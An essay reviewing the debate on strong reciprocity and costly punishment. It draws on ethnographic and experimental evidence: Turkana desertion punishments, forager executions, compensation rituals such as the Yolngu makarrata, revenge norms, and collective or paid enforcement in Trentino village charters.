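Marco Casari replied with a case of costly punishment from northern Italy, where two people apparently spent a night cutting down 1,800 of someone's young grapevines. The same community had seen seven such attacks in five years, and the culprits usually remained unknown. Casari regards this as punishment by peers, but the damage alone doesn't show whether the owner had broken a rule, injured the attackers or merely done better than they had. Field evidence is more realistic than experiments, but it often lacks the information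 needed to identify a motive.

Defenders of strong reciprocity also cite evidence that games predict real behaviour. Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson describe Brazilian fishermen who catch shrimp in plastic traps and choose the size of the holes they cut in them. Large holes let young shrimp escape, which helps everyone's future catch but reduces the catch of the fisherman who cuts them. Men who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes. This is good evidence that such games measure cooperativeness, but it doesn't show whether people who fine others in a game also punish people outside it.

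Guala (2012) repeats in *Strong reciprocity is real*, his answer to the replies, that the motives exist but that nobody has shown they are effective.

### Groups that punish cowards and bullies

Bowles and his colleagues do have evidence of punishment in war, from Mathew and Boyd's study of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who go on raids without any central authority to order them to fight. If a man deserts or behaves like a coward, his community discusses whether he did wrong. If they decide he did, men of his own age group beat him. The punishers give up time and may lose a useful relationship. According to later work by Mathew, the Turkana also disapprove of people who leave punishment to others, which reduces the temptation to do so.

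This is probably the best-documented case of norm enforcement in a society without courts. Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard have questioned whether the punishers are disinterested. A man's age-mates may have to fight beside him on the next raid, so they have their own reasons to want him to be brave. But they care about how he will behave towards the whole party, and they punish him after a public judgement, so neither personal revenge nor an attempt to dominate him explains the beating well.

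Hunter-gatherers sometimes go further and execute people. In his reply to Guala, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reports on 50 foraging societies that he considers similar to those of the late Ice Age. Ethnographers had recorded capital punishment in 24 of them. In 11, people executed someone for intimidating the group through sorcery, in five for repeated murder, and in three for acting as a tyrant. Only one society executed someone for theft, and only one for cheating over meat.

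If Boehm's figures are representative, foragers reserved their most severe punishment for people who terrorised them rather than for free riders. In doing so, they were enforcing a norm against intimidation. The figures are rough because Inuit and Australian societies make up much of the sample and people had reason to hide executions from colonial officials, who treated them as murder.

Executioners can be killed in revenge. When the elders of the Aranda of central Australia sentenced a wrongdoer to death for a crime, they sent young men to kill him. The ethnographer T. G. H. Strehlow described two cases in which the dead man's relatives thought the sentence unjust. They saw the execution as a murder that they had to avenge, and they killed the executioners.

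### Payment and ritual after an injury

Most offences have a particular victim, and small societies often try to satisfy that person instead of punishing the offender for everyone's benefit. *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* (Fitouchi and Singh, 2023) begins with the makarrata, a ceremony that the Yolngu of northern Australia sometimes held after a member of one clan killed a member of another. The two clans faced each other across a clearing. Men from the killer's clan ran back and forth while the victim's clan threw spears without points at them. Then the killer ran while the victim's clan threw spears with points. At the end, the killer's group danced up to the other side, and one of the victim's clansmen stabbed the killer through the thigh.

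The ceremony let the injured clan hurt the killer in public, but within limits that both clans understood. Fitouchi and Singh think such customs spread because they help people resume cooperation and avoid a feud. In their example, one man steals another's pig. The victim wants the value of the pig back, and also wants to deter the thief and anyone watching from robbing him in the future. If the thief only has to return the pig, he risks nothing by stealing it. If the victim takes too much, the thief may retaliate. The two men and their relatives, who would be drawn into a feud, therefore benefit from agreeing on a penalty in between.

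A penalty designed only to deter would depend on how often offenders are caught. If someone who steals a pig is caught half the time, the penalty would have to exceed two pigs to make stealing unprofitable. If he is caught one time in ten, it would have to exceed ten. But Baumard notes that when people in experiments choose penalties, they consider how much harm the offender did and whether it was deliberate, and mostly ignore how likely such offenders are to be caught. In societies without a state, compensation also rises with the harm, so a killer owes more than a cattle thief. This is evidence that people care more about matching the penalty to the wrong than about calculating incentives, though penalties based on a rough sense of what an offender owes may still deter well enough.

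Fitouchi and Singh tested their theory on 97 offences among the Kiowa of North America, 302 among the Mentawai of Indonesia, and published accounts of the Nuer of South Sudan. Outsiders to a dispute rarely punished anyone, doing so in 6.6 percent of offences among the Kiowa. They more often tried to stop fights and reconcile the two sides. Offenders paid the victims, and the parties held ceremonies to restore goodwill. When an offender paid nothing, cooperation tended to decline. Wiessner found a similar pattern among the Enga of Papua New Guinea. In one study of village courts, compensation followed 98 percent of offences, and in another study she found no punishment by outsiders in 333 cases.

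These results count against the idea that bystanders routinely punish on principle. They conflict less with the Turkana evidence than they might seem to. The owner of a stolen pig can accept compensation, but no one person can accept it for desertion on a raid, because the deserter has let everybody down. Communities may therefore leave victims to deal with ordinary injuries themselves, and act together when the whole group is the victim.

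Many victims accept goods as compensation instead of taking violent revenge, so it is also hard to maintain that they want only to see the offender suffer. Most laboratory games don't offer that choice. Some of what looks like a desire to hurt may be a demand for repayment that players can't satisfy under the rules.

### When revenge is the rule

Some societies give wronged people a right to retaliate. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) describe several examples in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, a study of records from 131 mostly non-industrial societies. Among the Iban of Borneo, a man who killed his wife's lover owed the dead man's family nothing. But if the lover killed the husband, he had to give the husband's family two valuable old jars, or he and his descendants became their slaves. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, people thought it right for a wronged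 husband or wife to act against adultery, perhaps with help from relatives, but wrong for the community to organise a response.

An Iban husband who killed his wife's lover was both taking revenge and enforcing a rule, with the approval of others who accepted that rule. A lover who killed the husband committed the same physical act but broke the rule.

In a feud or a culture of honour, retaliation can become a duty. If people despise a man who lets an insult pass, he may retaliate to avoid their contempt even when he no longer feels angry. His relatives may press him to retaliate because their safety depends on the family's reputation. A man who takes revenge in these settings is also obeying a norm.

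We can still ask what would make the punisher stop. Someone who mainly wants to obey the rule should accept whatever the community regards as enough, such as a payment or a wound in the thigh. Someone who wants the offender to suffer may refuse a payment that everyone else thinks is fair. Someone who wants to intimidate has a reason to take more than the rule allows, because people will then fear him more. Many small societies distinguish proportionate from excessive retaliation, which suggests that people there recognise the difference.

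But a norm of revenge does not necessarily serve the group. The killing will continue even if both families follow their own rules, as long as each believes the other struck the last unjustified blow. Guala argues that such violence threatens small societies more than it holds them together. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, fights that start over adultery can spread until the village splits. Some societies consider a killer polluted until he has been purified, even if he had a reason to kill.

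### Why people leave punishment to others

A community that wants to punish an offender without starting a feud has to keep the offender's relatives from taking revenge. Boehm found that in six of ten foraging societies, the group did this by asking a close relative of the condemned man to kill him, usually in an ambush. Anyone in the family who wanted revenge would then have to take it on one of their own relatives. In one tribal case everybody took part, so that nobody could say who had struck the fatal blow. The Walbiri of Australia chose a punisher and appointed others to prevent retaliation against him.

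Punishing together is safer, and each punisher also loses less. Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Bowles built a model in 2010 in which each punisher's loss shrinks as more people join in. Suppose that stopping a bully is worth 5 to each member of a group, but a person who confronts him alone would lose 12, so nobody will do it alone. If four people act together and each loses only 3, all four come out ahead. In the model, people first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Some members still leave the punishing to others, but cooperation can survive in a group with both kinds of member.

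Bowles and his colleagues cite this model to show that strong reciprocity never required lone punishers. This is a fair reply to Guala, but it also narrows the disagreement, because an unselfish motive is much less necessary to explain punishment when each person loses little and the benefit is large. Requiring several people to agree also filters out personal grudges. In an experiment by Casari and Luigi Luini, groups cooperated more when punishment required support from more than one member, partly because members took less revenge and punished cooperators less.

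Offenders are also less likely to retaliate against an unaffected third party than against their victim. Mediators can carry offers between people who would fight if they met. A state forbids private revenge and pays police officers to take the risk of retaliation.

Between about 1200 and 1800, more than 200 villages in the Trentino region of northern Italy adopted written charters to protect their common pastures from overuse. They hired guards who could fine offenders and keep a third of the money, so punishing was a paid job instead of a sacrifice. Villagers who reported an offence could also earn a share. The guards could not use violence, and a local court settled disputes. The guards collected most of their fines from outsiders, perhaps because villagers seldom broke the rules or because their neighbours preferred to deal with them through gossip and reproach. Small villages and those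 in the most remote valleys were less likely to adopt a charter, presumably because people there could already keep an eye on one another.
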